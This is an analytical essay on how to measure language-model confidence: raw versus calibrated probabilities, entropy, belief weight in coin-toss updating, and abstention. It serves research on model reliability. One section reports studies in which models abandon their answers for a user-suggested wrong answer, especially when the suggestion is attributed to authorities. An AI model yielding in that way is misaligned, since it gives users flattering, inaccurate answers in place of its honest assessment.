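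The raw probabilities look almost useless in this table, but this can be explained by their bunching near 1, without assuming that calibration brings the score closer to the model's real belief. For example, three two-option questions with logit gaps of 5, 10 and 20 have raw probabilities of 0.993, 0.99995 and practically 1, which are hardly distinguishable in a regression. With a temperature of 4.1, they become 0.77, 0.92 and 0.99. The researchers put both measures on a common scale before comparing them, but that stretches the raw values without changing how they bunch together. Converting them to log-odds would have solved the problem. With two options, the raw log-odds equal the calibrated ones multiplied by the temperature, so they predict behaviour equally well. With four options, the two can differ slightly because a temperature can reorder the questions by confidence, although the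 paper says that it can't.

### Yielding to a suggestion

In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo and colleagues used the entropy of sampled answers, with no calibration. They call their method MUSE. After measuring the entropy, they reduced each question to the correct answer and three random wrong ones, let the model choose, then offered a further wrong answer and asked it to make a final decision. These are the percentages of questions on which the seven models switched to the new answer, on average:

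| Questions | All samples had agreed | Samples had varied |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0 | 39.6 |
| Medical treatment | 24.5 | 35.1 |
| Economics | 10.1 | 37.6 |
| Business | 16.2 | 29.9 |

In 27 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, models switched more often on questions where their samples had varied. The size of the effect ranged from almost nothing to about 70 percentage points. The largest effect was for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, where the switching rate rose from 7.0% to 77.2%, though the reported averages imply that the 77.2% is based on only about 35 questions.

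Entropy was a poor guide to which *model* would stick to its answers. Judging by the reported rates, Gemma 3 27B's samples agreed about 92% of the time on the diagnosis questions, and Olmo 3.1 32B's about 40%. Gemma therefore had the lower entropy, yet it switched its answer on 41.0% of the questions, compared with 13.1% for Olmo.

Guo and colleagues count a switch after unanimous samples as "pure sycophancy", which means giving in to please the user. Some of these switches may have another cause. The description of the method suggests that they measured entropy over all ten original options. If all the samples had agreed on a wrong answer, that answer was missing from the reduced question two thirds of the time and was the new suggestion one time in nine. A model that switched to it was returning to the answer it had given in every sample.

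Here too, models generally switched to the suggested answer more often when it was a wrong answer they had often chosen themselves, or when the prompt attributed it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists.

### Equal scores with different evidence behind them

Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses and another has seen it land heads 20 times in 40. Both should give the next toss a 50% chance of heads, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. If the next toss is heads, the first person should raise that estimate to 60% and the second to only 51%. Their distributions were identical before that toss, so no entropy score or temperature could have shown that the second person's estimate would change less.

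Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested language models on this task. They call the current prediction the belief's content, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure the weight, they gave a model information suggesting a proportion π of heads, then added *m* new tosses with a proportion κ of heads, and fitted

$$p_{\text{after}} = \text{constant} + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\frac{a}{S}$$

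Here *a* is the influence of the old information and *S* is the influence of the new. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 0.78 and *S* is 0.195, which gives the correct weight of 64. Because the weight *w* is a ratio, it stays the same if a model's probabilities are all compressed by the same factor. Temperature scaling does roughly this to probabilities near 0.5, so calibration would change the weight very little.

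The researchers gave nine open models 64 tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the counts. An ideal observer would treat the two alike. The models didn't, and the weight also depended on whether the researchers asked for the chance of heads on the next toss or the expected number of heads in the next hundred:

| Model | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred |
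|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 | 20 | 9 |

In six of the models, they also compared cases where the record and the summary had produced estimates within 0.02 of each other. After 16 further tosses, the two estimates moved by clearly different amounts in five of the six models. The summary-based estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record-based estimate in four models, while the record-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far in Qwen3.8-27B. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, the weight was between 58 and 67 with either the record or the summary.

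Li and colleagues set a model's answer by changing its activations, much as the abstention study did. In two 8-billion-parameter models, the change lasted through a neutral passage, but 16 new tosses removed most of it. So an intervention that raises a model's confidence may not make its answer harder to change.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to factual questions. An observer has to estimate a coin's bias, and a probability of 0.5 doesn't show how precise that estimate is. For a single fact with two possible answers and an adviser of known accuracy, the formula for *c*′ depends only on the current probability, so two ideal observers who both start at 0.80 will reach the same probability given the same advice. Language models aren't ideal observers, though, and Gemma's confidence in a latitude changed by different amounts depending on whether it could see its own earlier answer.

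### Does calibration remove the belief?

One objection to using calibrated scores in a study of belief is that calibration moves a score towards how often the model is right, but people and models can firmly hold false beliefs. If a model is 99% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time, a calibrated score of 0.60 describes its accuracy and hides its overconfidence, which may be what the study is about.

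Suppose a model has a logit gap of 6 on every two-option question, and half the questions are about history and half about popular misconceptions.

| | Accuracy | Raw probability | One temperature (5.46) | Separate temperatures (2.73 and 14.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Misconceptions | 0.60 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With a separate temperature for each domain, the model seems much less sure about the misconceptions, although its logits are the same. That impression is wrong if the model is also equally unlikely to change either kind of answer when challenged. Any correction fitted separately to each domain, including Platt scaling and binned maps, has this problem.

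The objection is much weaker against a single temperature for all questions. In the example, one temperature keeps the two domains equal, as they are in the logits. If some misconceptions had a gap of 6 and others a gap of 2, the first group would still score higher. A single temperature removes only the model's average overconfidence, which researchers can report separately by comparing the confidence before scaling, 0.998, with the overall accuracy of 0.75.

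The raw probability is also a doubtful measure of the true strength of the belief. It describes how often the model would give that answer when sampled at a temperature of 1, but other behaviour doesn't match it. For GPT-4o, a calibrated confidence of 0.80 corresponds to a raw probability above 0.99. A model that sure of its answer should give it when told to answer only above 46% confidence, but GPT-4o abstained half the time. Similarly, Qwen 2.5 32B changed its answer on 48.9% of the diagnosis questions where all 100 of its samples had agreed. Much of the "overconfidence" in raw probabilities may therefore come from how a model picks its words and have little to do with how firmly it holds an answer.

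Accuracy is best seen as a convenient unit for the score, and behaviour could supply another. One could fit a curve that predicts from the logit gap whether the model will keep its answer after a standard objection:

$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b\,\times\,\text{gap}\,-\,a)}}$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, a gap of 2 gives a 50% chance of keeping the answer and a gap of 6 gives 88%. Fitting the curve requires no answer key, so the method also works for moral and political questions. Fitting it separately in each domain shows whether the same gap gives the same chance of keeping the answer in both. The result applies only to the objection used, since the advice experiments gave a different curve for each level of the adviser's accuracy.

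### Raw, calibrated or both

| What the study wants to know | What to use |
|---|---|
| How likely an answer is to be right | Calibrated scores, with a temperature for each domain if necessary |
| Which answers one model will keep or withhold | Log-odds from the raw logits, or scores calibrated with one temperature |
| Whether the model is overconfident | Raw probabilities and accuracy, with the fitted temperature |
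| Whether it holds answers more firmly in one domain or state than another | Scores with one shared temperature and with separate ones, plus a test of behaviour |
| What it will tell a user about its certainty | Stated confidence |

In the fourth case, the two sets of scores can disagree. If a difference appears only with separate temperatures, as in the example with misconceptions, it comes from accuracy and isn't evidence of a firmer belief. If a difference appears with a shared temperature and disappears with separate ones, the model's logits have spread further apart without a matching gain in accuracy. Only the model's behaviour can show whether this is just a change of scale or a real increase in resistance to objections. If further training doubles a model's logit gaps but the model gives way to the same objections as often as before, the higher score doesn't mean a stronger belief.
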